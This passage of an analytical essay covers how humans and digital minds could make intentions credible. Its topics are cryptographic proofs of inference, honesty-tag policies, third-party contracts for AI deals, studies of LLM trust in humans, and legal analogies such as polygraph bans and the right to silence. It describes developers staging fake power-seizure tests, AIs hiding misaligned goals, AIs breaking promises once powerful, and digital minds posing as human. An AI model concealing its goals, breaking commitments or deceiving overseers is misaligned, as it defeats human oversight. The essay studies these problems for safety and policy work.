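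For now, AI systems cannot prove their intentions any more than humans can. In the earlier formulas, this means p is zero, so silence about intentions is not evidence of anything and the correct silence penalty is zero for everyone. A company that marked the bookkeeper down today because an AI had offered "cryptographic proof" would probably be mistaking a proof about computation for a proof about intention.

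If someone did find a way to prove intentions, the proof would apply to particular weights. It would be useless without a second proof that those weights were the ones in use. Minds that have trouble with this second proof would therefore be the first to fall behind, however good their intentions. (Some owners could avoid the trouble by choosing a different design, which raises the question of what their choice reveals.)

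Very large models and those that handle long texts would be at a disadvantage, because they take longer to prove. When Solberg increased the text from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the proving time rose from 92.5 to 398 seconds. Designs that save computation in normal use may save much less in the proof. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, activates only a small part of its network for each token. One such model with 30 billion parameters uses about a tenth of them at a time, but Sable still took 85 seconds to prove it, about 70% of the time it needed for an ordinary model of similar size.

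A mind that keeps learning would need a new commitment every time its weights changed, because each commitment applies to one fixed set of weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, making a commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. A mind that learned something from every conversation would spend much of its time making commitments. Each change might also invalidate the proof of its intentions, since that proof applied to the old weights.

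An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Zhou argues that when an agent acquires new tools as it works, its credentials should become invalid until a person or organization approves the change. An agent with a fixed set of tools would be easier to certify than one that looks for new tools as needed.

Checking a model by running it again takes less computation, but it favors models that reliably give the same answer. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency differed by a factor of 5.8. A model's identity might also be provable in one data center but not in another because, as Song notes, GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

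Systems with unusual architectures might be the last to be able to prove their intentions. Researchers would probably develop a test for the most widely used designs first, since more customers would want it. A test that looked for a particular pattern in one type of network might not be valid for another. A brain emulation could prove which software it was running and still have no test for its intentions.

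Biological humans can't supply even the first kind of proof, because they have no weights to commit to and nobody can rerun them. They could lose work as a result, even where nobody distrusts them. Zhou proves that if one agent in the middle of a chain is unverifiable, nobody can verify the chain from end to end, and this affects every agent that depends on the unverifiable agent's output. Suppose one AI reads invoices, a human bookkeeper approves them, and a second AI pays them. The company could prove that both AIs ran correctly, but not that the payments followed from the invoices. It might then move the bookkeeper to the start of the chain, where she would set the rules, or replace her with a third AI.

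## Humans who want AI systems to believe their promises

Humans already want AI systems to believe things that humans cannot prove. For example, a developer might offer a model a reward for admitting that its goals differ from the developer's, or for doing its best on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer cannot prove that it intends to keep this promise, so the AI has to judge whether to believe it. An AI that knows no human can prove an intention has no reason to treat the lack of proof as a sign of bad faith, though it has other reasons to doubt the offer.

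### Why an AI might doubt an offer

In *Being honest with AIs*, a post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden gives the main reasons an AI might doubt a human's promise. Humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers, and they routinely put it in invented situations to see what it will do. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that a model usually can't tell its developer's staff from customers impersonating them, and that no law protects an AI from fraud.

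Developers have good reasons for some of this deception. They may train a model on false instructions for making weapons so that it is less useful to criminals, mislead it about the safeguards around it, or stage a chance to seize power to see whether it does. Redwood Research argues that these practices need not ruin a developer's credibility, because the developer could tell the model that some of what it has seen on these subjects is false without saying which parts. Experiments on how models behave in strange situations do more damage to that credibility. A model that expects an endless variety of made-up scenarios may assume that a generous offer is made up too.

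Suppose a model receives 1,000 offers of a reward for admitting its real goals, and 990 of them are experiments. The reward is worth 100 to the model, and the admission does it 10 worth of harm, because the developer may retrain or retire it afterward. The model should accept only if an offer is at least 10% likely to be genuine. Each is only 1% likely to be, so it turns down all of them, including the ten sincere ones. As with the silence penalty, honest senders suffer for what others do, but here they suffer because the developer's own experiments gave the model a low prior that any offer is genuine.

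Even a sincere developer may be unable to keep some promises. For example, it might promise a model that only a small group will ever see what the model reveals about its welfare. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that people and organizations cannot reliably forget information at will, and may later leak it by accident.

### How much language models trust people

An AI could have good reasons to doubt a particular offer without being biased against humans in general. Bo, Mok and Anderson looked for such a bias in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026). In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model's average rating was higher for the human experts, by 5 to 31 points.

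The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on them equally often. But when the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. Their preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%. When the researchers labeled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference.

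In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regressions imply the following rates for a typical task:

| Models | Chose the better predictor when it was human | Chose the better predictor when it was the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

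The remaining gap in 2026 fell just short of statistical significance. The newer models' average ratings of humans and algorithms were also nearly equal, though all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance.

These tests measure ability, but a developer that makes an offer needs the AI to believe in its intentions. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) studied this with a trust game. A model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 12,000 invented news articles, forum threads and similar documents. The documents for one copy described people mostly using AI assistants to help others, while those for another described people mostly using them to exploit others.

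Each copy then saw a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges. In some games a random device set the amount returned, but the other player still received whatever was not returned.

| Who decides the return | Record | Sent by the model that read about helpful users | Sent by the model that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
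| A random device | generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The model that had read about exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record, but most of its money to a device with the same record. Trusting the device was also unwise, so the model seems to have been reacting to the idea of a person choosing to cheat it. It also sent little to AI-assistant users with a generous record, although both models predicted that such a user would return about $15 if sent the full $10. The two models still differed when told that a platform had verified a person's record. OLMo, another open model, showed a weaker form of the same pattern. After reading the documents about exploitative users, it sent $1.50 to a person with a bad record and $3.50 to a device.

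Kumar and colleagues created this distrust on purpose, so their result shows how a presumption against people could arise. A small amount of training text may be enough to produce it. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured what 20 models predict without such training. The researchers showed each model five past exchanges and had it predict what share of the tripled money the second player would return. They generated five new exchanges from that prediction, showed them to the model, and repeated this 30 times, until the original examples no longer mattered. In games between people, the second player returns 37% on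 average. Sending money is profitable only if the share is above a third, so a slightly lower prediction is enough to make it look unprofitable. GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to human behavior, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that people would return less than they do.

Particular models show some pessimism about humans, and models lean slightly toward algorithms when judging ability, but current models as a group show no clear presumption against humans. None of the experiments tested whether a model would believe a promise when misplaced trust would harm it, which is the case that matters most for deals.

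### Marking the statements that are meant to be believed

One remedy is for developers to stop staging fake deals. Redwood Research lists situations in which humans may one day need an AI to believe them, such as paying it for evidence about its goals, asking for its consent, or telling it that another copy has accepted a deal. Developers would not lie in these situations or invent ones that closely resemble them. This would rule out some useful experiments, and it is unclear how much resemblance to allow.

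Another remedy is to mark the statements an AI can rely on. In Forethought's draft policy, an AI company chooses a pair of *honesty tags* and promises never to lie in statements between them. Only a few designated administrators may use the tags. The company trains its models to recognize the real tags and ignore lookalikes, and it filters the tags out of whatever customers and other employees type. It logs every use of the tags, and a compliance officer checks the log each quarter and publishes a report. The company also promises not to punish whistleblowers.

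The policy has two exceptions. The text a model first learns from may include false statements between the tags, so that the model can read ordinary discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with tagged lies if the model must withstand any possible input and the company can't filter the tags, but only after training that model not to rely on them.

In the example with 1,000 offers, suppose the company tags the ten sincere ones and, by mistake, one experiment. A tagged offer is then 91% likely to be sincere, well above the 10% that the model needs. The other 989 experiments can go on as before.

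If a company tagged most of its true statements, an AI would have reason to disbelieve the untagged ones. Forethought therefore wants companies to use the tags rarely, and says that a model should not normally treat a missing tag as a sign of deception.

The AI still has to trust that the policy exists, that the company follows it and that the filter works. Forethought hopes that models will learn this from public discussion of the policy and from the company's logs and internal messages, which would go into the training data with any violations left in. Advanced models might tell real discussions from invented ones. But Kumar and colleagues' models took their view of users from invented documents, so a model's belief in an honesty policy is fairly weak evidence that the policy is real, and a capable model would presumably know this.

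Redwood Research knows of no cryptographic signature scheme that a language model could check without an outside tool. A model that used such a tool would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

The tags also guarantee only that the company means what it says at the time. It might sincerely tell a model that it will pay in 2030 and then change owners in 2029. The draft does not yet specify how the company could change the policy itself, though Forethought strongly recommends that any real policy specify this.

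Redwood Research also suggests compensating AIs that lose by helping humans, including AIs that humans deceived. Suppose a developer promises a model 15 for each admission it makes in an experiment, which covers its loss of 10 and gives it a share of the benefit. Even if only 1% of offers are genuine, the model should accept if it thinks the developer is at least 61% likely to keep this promise. The developer might not work out what it owes until much later, when more advanced AIs can investigate the past, so it would need to save its models and records. Forethought's draft commits the company to saving them, but includes only a broad intention to pay.

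### A contract held by someone else

If a developer breaks its promise, the AI cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a way around this that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil:

1. The AI names several people it trusts to keep a promise.
2. The developer signs a separate contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer. The developer agrees to pay the person if the AI is safe and useful for a fixed term and would spend the money acceptably.
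3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.
4. If the developer refuses to pay, the person sues and spends any settlement as the AI asks.

The public recommendation is there because a contract has to impose obligations on both sides.

Under this scheme, the AI has to trust that courts will enforce an ordinary contract between humans, and that the people it chose will keep a promise that no court would enforce. It does not have to trust the developer, or hope that a human court will side with an AI against humans. Nardo suggests that the AI spread the contracts over several people and countries. If each person is 80% likely to keep the promise, the AI can expect to receive 80% of the money on average, whether it relies on one person or five. But with five people who decide independently, the chance of getting nothing falls from 20% to 0.03%.

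If the developer had faked the contracts, all five would be worthless. Mikhail Samin raises this problem in a comment on the proposal, and Nardo has no clever solution. An AI that browses the internet and holds video calls would be harder to fool than one that sees only text its developer has edited. But David Manheim replies that humans would also find such an AI harder to monitor.

Other commenters worry about the intermediaries. One suggests putting the money in escrow, so that the trusted people decide whether the AI has earned it but can never keep it themselves. The developer would have to provide the money upfront, which might deter it from taking part. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, asks what would stop the developer from bankrupting these people or settling with them quietly, and suggests that they should forfeit their own assets if they betray either side. Buck Shlegeris would replace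 them with a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AIs. Nardo now thinks that credibility will come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic devices.

### Whether humans should make such deals

Some people think humans should not try to make themselves believable in this way. Stephen Fowler, another commenter on Nardo's proposal, fears it would make blackmail more credible and give AIs a new way to manipulate society. The AIs that persuaded humans they were owed something might simply be the best manipulators. If bargaining with AIs became normal, individual researchers might also start making their own deals.

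*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It opposes a more ambitious deal, in which humans let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the future. The researchers expect that the AI would not value promises for their own sake, and that nobody could punish it for breaking them once it was powerful enough. Even if some AIs could bind themselves to their promises, humans could not tell which ones had.

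One analogy compares humans judging an AI's honesty to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. Even if 90% of the cars on the lot work, the purchase may be a bad one, because a salesman who sees that the buyer knows nothing about cars can bring out a broken one. If the AI offered humans a tool for checking its honesty, they would have the same difficulty judging the tool.

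This objection is strongest when humans have to deliver first. In Nardo's scheme, the AI works first, and humans pay only after verifying that it behaved well. Nardo limits the scheme to AIs that cannot yet take over, and If Anyone Builds It concedes that weaker AIs may keep their deals. One commenter would delay payment until society can reliably catch dangerous AIs. That would make the deal safer for humans but harder for the AI to believe, because much could change while it waited.

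The researchers also point out that humans often stop honoring agreements when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans. The researchers use this as a reason to doubt AIs, but humans have most of the power for now, so an AI could doubt humans for the same reason.

Humans may have a reason to pay AIs even without a deal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety. By saving copies of these AIs, humans could keep the restrictions now and pay the AIs once the danger had passed.

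### Deposits, guarantors and track records

Any mind that cannot prove its intentions can try to make cheating unprofitable instead. It might put down a deposit, which it loses if someone catches it cheating. The deposit is large enough if:

chance of detection × deposit ≥ gain from cheating

If a sender would gain 100 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit must be at least 200. Honest senders get the deposit back, so it costs them much less than burning money to prove their quality.

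The deposit must be larger if the judge sometimes punishes honest senders by mistake. Honest senders then risk losing their deposits too, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of punishing an honest sender.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed, no mistakes | Deposit needed if 5% of honest senders lose theirs | Average loss to an honest sender in that case |
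|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 118 | 6 |
| 50% | 200 | 222 | 11 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

In the last row, being honest costs as much on average as cheating would gain, so few honest senders would agree to the deposit.

Many minds could not afford a deposit large enough to make their promises credible. If a bookkeeper could steal $500,000 with a 50% chance of being caught, she would need to deposit $1 million. An AI that cannot own property cannot make a deposit. Its owner could pay, but the risk of losing the deposit would deter the AI only if the AI cared about the owner's money. Deposits therefore favor rich minds over poor ones that are just as honest.

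A company that makes a promise to an AI can usually afford a deposit, but its chance of being caught breaking the promise may be tiny. If it had a 1% chance of being caught cheating an AI out of 100, it would need to deposit 10,000. Logs, whistleblowers and trusted people who can sue all increase that chance. If they raised it to 50%, a deposit of 200 would be enough.

A mind without savings might find a guarantor, who promises to cover the loss if it cheats. Suppose a bookkeeper's cheating would cost her company 100. A guarantor who thinks she is 20% likely to cheat must charge at least 20 to break even, while one who has known her for years and puts the risk at 2% could charge 2. She gains most from a guarantor who knows her better than the company does. For an AI with an unfamiliar architecture, the only such guarantor may be its developer, which wants to sell it.

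Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between minds that cannot read each other. A developer could start building a track record with AIs now, which takes time instead of money. Nardo, for example, would be happy to donate $100 to a charity at Claude's request as part of a test of dealmaking. By the formula Zhou uses for repeated checks, an AI that knew of 20 kept promises and no broken ones could be 95% confident that the developer breaks at most 14% of its promises, if those 20 were a fair sample. They might not be, since keeping a $100 promise is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it owed $100 million. The AI may also have only the developer's word that the 20 payments were made.

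### An agent that both sides can inspect

A human could also hand the decision to a program that others can read. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment by Erlei on markets like car repair, where customers cannot easily tell whether they needed what the expert sold them. Human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their choices to an AI agent with a transparent objective. When customers could not see the objective, they trusted AI experts less than human ones. People may also be less generous toward machines in general. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which people behaved less prosocially when they knew that the other player was GPT.

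The customers in Erlei's experiment needed to understand only a simple objective. Bostrom and Shulman consider a much more demanding case, a *treaty bot*, an AI that two parties build to enforce their agreement. It could handle agreements that depend on judgment, which are hard to write into a legal contract. For many purposes it would have to be at least as intelligent as a human.

Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for parties that distrust each other to gain confidence in such a bot. They could build it together and make it understandable to both, but this fails if one of them cannot spot a subtle flaw the other has planted. Or the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. The less capable party then has less to fear from hidden functions, but may be unable to design a good enough bot.

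In a deal between humans and an advanced AI, the humans would probably be the less capable party. They could write a simple program that holds a payment and releases it on a certain date. The AI could easily check the code, though it would still need evidence that this was the program running. A program that judged whether the AI had been "safe and useful" for two years would be far harder to write. The humans could ask the AI to write it, but they would then depend on a program built by the other side that they could not check.

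Hiring another advanced AI to inspect the bot would help only if the humans had some reason to trust the inspector. Humans have more reason to trust bots made for their own internal use, since they may know and trust the builders. More capable minds have better options. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical case in which two superintelligences supervise the construction of a third and gradually hand over power to it.

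Even a treaty bot that both sides understand can do harm if nobody can overrule it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that binding commitments by AI systems can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. If humans defined good behavior badly in the agreement, the bot might pay an AI that had found a loophole, and the humans could not stop the payment.

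## Laws against demanding proof and laws against reading guilt into silence

Deposits and guarantors help a mind that has money or friends. A law could protect other minds by forbidding the company to demand proof, or by allowing proof but forbidding the company to hold silence against anyone. Both kinds of law already exist for humans, and researchers have measured some of their effects.

### Forbidding the question

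The lie detector test is probably the closest employers have come to demanding proof of intentions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 ended most of this testing in the United States. It generally prevents employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or test staff, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act* adds that employers may not request a test or punish anyone for refusing one.

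A ban on asking for proof would not be enough, because honest applicants could still volunteer for a test. Employers would then start to wonder about the rest, and unraveling would begin. Mometrix's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988)* explains that the Act also bars employers from basing a hiring decision on a voluntary test. A law to protect the bookkeeper would likewise have to stop the company from using proofs that digital minds volunteer. This would be harder than banning polygraphs, because a digital mind could publish its proof and the company could check it in private.

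The Act does not apply to federal, state and local governments, or to some private employees whom the federal government tests for national security reasons. According to the Department of Labor's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (2022), a poster that employers must display, the Act also allows tests of some applicants to security firms and drug companies, and of employees whom a firm reasonably suspects of theft or embezzlement.

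Many of these exceptions cover jobs in which one dishonest person can do great harm, and lawmakers would probably add similar ones to a ban on proofs of intention. Suppose that 80% of minds are trustworthy, and that the company gains 1 from a good deal and loses 5 from a bad one. If a law banned proof, the company would lose 0.2 on the average deal, so it would hire nobody. If proof were legal and 90% of trustworthy minds had it, the company could safely hire 720 of every 1,000 minds. Employers would press for exemptions for such jobs, which might well include running a company's payments.

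Employers also lost fairly little when the polygraph was banned, because it measures signs of stress and makes many mistakes. A reliable proof of intention would be much more useful to them. Criminal records are a better guide to the effects of hiding information that employers find useful.

### What employers assume when they cannot ask

Many US cities, counties and states have "ban the box" laws, named after the box on an application form that asks about criminal records. The laws bar employers from asking until late in the hiring process. They are mainly meant to help people with records find work. Supporters also hoped to reduce racial gaps in employment, since Black men are more likely than other applicants to have a record.

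Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the bans took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant a typically Black or white name and either a criminal record or none. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterward.

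The bans helped people with records. But a Black applicant without a record could no longer show this on the form, and employers seem to have guessed from his name whether he had one. According to the Cato Institute's *Does 'Ban the Box' Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, supporters of such laws seem to expect employers who lack information to assume the best about everyone.

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, measured employment rather than callbacks, comparing places that adopted a ban at different times. They found that bans reduced the employment of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. An earlier version, *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, also reported a fall of 2.3 points for young Hispanic men without degrees. According to Econofact, the effect on young Black men grew over time, and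 bans on checking applicants' credit histories also made employers less likely to hire Black applicants.

Other researchers dispute the effect on employment. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that bans helped low-skilled Black workers and probably hurt women, who are less likely to have a conviction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*. When Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws, the estimate from one national survey barely changed, but a much larger survey no longer showed a clear effect. The evidence that employers guess is stronger than the evidence that their guesses reduced Black employment overall. Agan and Starr assigned names at random, so real differences between applicants can't explain the gap they found. However, they studied only young men applying for low-skilled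 jobs in one region.

Letting employers ask for proof can help Black workers, as drug testing shows. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, studied state laws that encouraged or discouraged drug testing by employers. Laws that encouraged testing raised Black workers' employment in testing industries by 7% to 30% and their relative wages by 1.4% to 13%. The largest increases were among low-skilled Black men. Without testing, employers seemed to hire white women instead of Black workers.

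Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013) reports a likely reason. In a national survey, 12% of Black and 13% of white Americans said they used illegal drugs, but hiring managers believed Black Americans were more likely to do so. A drug test let an applicant correct this mistake about himself. The gain was narrower than the percentages suggest. Wozniak told Mic's *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing* that the overall employment rate of Black men in these states did not change, but that they moved from worse jobs into better ones.

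### What a ban on proof would do to humans

In these studies, proof helped the good members of a group that employers distrusted. It can't help the bookkeeper in the same way, because she has nothing to show even where proof is legal. Trustworthy digital minds are the closest match to Black applicants without a criminal record, and they could lose their only defense against a general distrust of AI.

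Suppose a human competes for a job with three digital minds whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the company knows who is human. If proof is legal, the company hires the human only when all three digital minds have proved a quality below its estimate of the average human. If a law bans proof, the company rates every digital mind at 0.5 and hires from whichever group it rates higher.

| Company's rating of humans | Human's chance of the job if proof is legal | Human's chance if a law bans proof |
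|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 100% |

A ban therefore makes the company's opinion of each group decisive. Humans get every job of this kind if the company thinks slightly better of them than of digital minds, and none if it thinks slightly worse of them. When proof is legal, a human from a distrusted group can still win against weak rivals. In practice, references and interviews would make these outcomes less extreme, but the bookkeeper should want to know what people think of humans before she campaigns for a ban.

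Opinion could also change after the law passed. If digital minds served companies well for ten years, those companies might come to rate them above humans on average, and the ban would then lead them to exclude the people it was meant to protect.

A ban would hurt trustworthy digital minds in most cases. Suppose the company rates humans at 0.5. A digital mind with a quality of 0.9 then has an 81% chance of beating one human and two other digital minds if it can prove its quality, but a 25% chance under a ban. The company also loses, since the average quality of its hires falls from 0.77 to 0.5.

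When trust is generally low, a ban on proof can hurt trustworthy minds without helping anyone. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 minds are trustworthy, that 90% of these can prove it, and that a company loses as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one. If proof is legal, the company hires the 360 minds that show it and refuses the rest. If a law bans proof, the company can tell only that each mind has a 40% chance of being trustworthy, so it refuses all of them. The 360 lose their jobs, and the 40 trustworthy minds without proof are no better off.

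### Forbidding the inference

The other kind of law lets minds prove their intentions but forbids the receiver to hold silence against those that do not. The best-known example concerns defendants who refuse to testify. *Griffin v. California* (1965) arose from a murder trial in which the judge and prosecutor had commented on the defendant's silence. The U.S. Supreme Court later summarized its ruling as holding that such comments violate the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination because they penalize defendants for using it. The Court noted in *Griffin* that the courts or legislatures of 44 states already opposed such comments. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) describes the ruling as also forbidding jurors themselves to infer guilt from silence.

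This protection covers criminal trials. In US civil cases, a judge or jury may draw an adverse inference from silence. A company choosing a bookkeeper is making a private decision outside court, so a law that protected her would have to extend the idea to such decisions.

Suppose such a law made the company treat silence as uninformative and rate every silent mind at 0.5. Assume again that 900 of 1,000 minds are digital minds that can prove their intentions, and the other 100 are humans. Assume also that a human competes with three digital minds and that ties are broken at random.

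| Law | Human's chance if the company cannot tell who is human | Human's chance if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| No inference from silence | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| No proof | 25% | 25% |

A ban on reading guilt into silence helps humans whom the company does not recognize as human, but hurts those it does. Without the ban, a company that recognizes humans knows that a silent digital mind is hiding something, so it ranks the human higher. With the ban, every digital mind below 0.5 can stay silent and rank equally with the human. A human with a personhood credential would therefore have reason to oppose a ban that protected everyone's silence, and to prefer one that covered only minds unable to offer proof.

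A ban on inference is much better for trustworthy digital minds than a ban on proof, because those with a quality above 0.5 can still prove it. Under either ban, 450 digital minds with an average quality of 0.25 are rated 0.5, so together they get about 112 more points of trust than their quality warrants. Under a ban on proof, the 450 better digital minds lose the same amount. Under a ban on inference, they keep their ratings, and the loss falls on the company, which trusts silent minds too much. If the company can't tell who is human, the ban on inference raises its squared error by 138%, as a promise to rate silence at 0.5 did, while the ban on proof raises it by 333%.

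### The English rule

England took the opposite course from *Griffin*. As the Law Gazette reported, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a court draw inferences when a defendant does not testify, or when his defense relies on a fact that he did not tell the police but could reasonably have been expected to mention. Van Kessel notes in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent* that the European Court of Human Rights accepts such inferences as long as silence is not the only or main basis for a conviction.

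The condition about what a suspect could reasonably have mentioned is similar to the distinction between withholding proof and having none. A company that applied a similar rule to digital minds could count silence only against those able to offer proof. This would spare the bookkeeper, but the company would first have to find out which minds were able to offer it.

*Right of Silence*, by Bucke, Street and Brown, examines what suspects did under the new law. *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) compares the results with an earlier study of the same eight police stations. The comparison covers 1,785 suspects before the change and 1,227 after it.

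| | Before the 1994 Act | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer any question | 10% | 6% |
| Refused to answer some questions | 13% | 10% |

The rate of confession did not change significantly. Lawyers had typically advised their clients to stay silent, but now recommended giving the police an innocent explanation. Most of the lawyers in the study agreed that fewer defendants were refusing to testify. A minister told Parliament that people accused of serious crimes still kept silent more often than others (Hansard, 1998).

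Suspects spoke more when silence could count against them, much as digital minds would show more proofs. Unlike a proof, though, what a suspect says may be false. Some police officers said they were hearing more "flannel", meaning evasive talk. The study measured how often suspects answered questions, not how often they told the truth, and it had no comparison group where the law had stayed the same.

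### How the silence of the guilty could help the innocent

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the early 19th century that a right to silence helps only criminals, because an innocent person wants to explain herself. Seidmann and Stein agree that innocent people usually speak, but argue that the right still helps them by giving the guilty an alternative to lying.

In their model, the police have detained a suspect on circumstantial evidence and have a witness who has met the suspect once. The witness never lies, but she may know only that they met either at the crime scene or on one particular innocent occasion, such as a concert. The police ask the suspect when the meeting took place.

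An innocent suspect gives the true answer, which always fits what the witness says. A guilty suspect could claim to have met her at a concert, but he doesn't know which innocent occasion she might confuse with the crime. If he says they met at a concert and she says it was either at the crime scene or on a train, the jury knows he has lied and convicts him.

Suppose first that the jury may hold a suspect's silence against him. Only the guilty would stay silent, so silence amounts to a confession, and a guilty suspect does better to guess an occasion and hope that the witness mentions the same one. The jury knows that such guesses are sometimes right, so it cannot fully trust a story that matches the witness's. An innocent suspect who was at the concert and says so may therefore be convicted.

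Now suppose the jury must ignore silence. The guilty suspect says nothing, so the witness has no lie to expose. If her report is vague enough, the jury has a reasonable doubt and acquits him. Because guilty suspects now stay silent, the jury can believe any suspect who talks, including the one who was at the concert.

Seidmann and Stein work through an example in which a suspect may have met the witness on one of three innocent occasions, and the jury convicts anyone who is more than 90% likely to be guilty. The witness is more likely to confuse the crime with one of these occasions than with the other two, so only an innocent suspect who met her on that occasion is in danger of conviction.

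| Chance of guilt on the circumstantial evidence | Guilty acquitted without the right | Guilty acquitted with the right | Endangered innocent suspects convicted without the right | Endangered innocent suspects convicted with the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 69% | 42% | 100% | none | none |
| 69% to 77% | 29% | 58% | 12.5% | none |

If the evidence is weak, Bentham is correct, because the jury would acquit the innocent anyway. If the chance of guilt is above 77%, the right to silence makes no difference, because the jury would convict a silent suspect whichever occasion the witness mentioned. The right protects innocent people only in the narrow range between these two cases.

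Even there, the right also frees many guilty suspects. Among 1,000 suspects who are each 75% likely to be guilty, a jury without the right in place convicts about 8 of the 250 innocent suspects and acquits 219 of the 750 guilty ones. With the right, it convicts no innocent suspects but acquits about 438 guilty ones. So the right frees about 28 more guilty people for each innocent person it saves. A jury that convicts only when it is more than 90% sure of guilt in effect treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and by that standard the right does more harm than good in this case. Seidmann and Stein do not deny that the right does some social harm, and other numbers could give a better ratio.

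The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeper's claim to be human. If the company recognizes humans and rates them at 0.5, a digital mind with something to hide has a strong reason to pose as human, because the company would otherwise take its silence to mean a quality of 0. Suppose a false credential costs the equivalent of 0.1. If a law guaranteed silent digital minds a rating of 0.4, none would gain by buying a credential, and the company could believe everyone who claimed to be human. The bookkeeper would benefit from the law without using it herself. The company would bear the loss, because it would have to give a rating of 0.4 to digital minds whose average quality is 0.2.

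### Whether suspects and jurors behave this way

Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, objects that most suspects don't use the right. In the studies he cites, between 80% and 90% talked to the police. In one of them, 46% of suspects denied guilt or said nothing incriminating, while only 12% invoked their rights. If many guilty people lie even though they could stay silent, the right gives the jury little more reason to believe the innocent.

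Bibas, a former prosecutor, thinks these suspects are acting sensibly. Only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, so most care less about a future jury than about the police, who are free to treat silence as a sign of guilt. A good lie may send the police after someone else. Lying is also less risky than it is in the model, because most lies are vague denials that nobody can disprove. In one study of 173 interrogations, the police never got a suspect to commit to a demonstrably false alibi. Other guilty suspects confess early, to get a lighter sentence or trade information about their partners.

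The bookkeeper might face a similar problem. A law could forbid the company to count silence in its final choice, but a recruiter may have already counted it when deciding whom to interview. The law would help little if most applicants are eliminated before the final choice.

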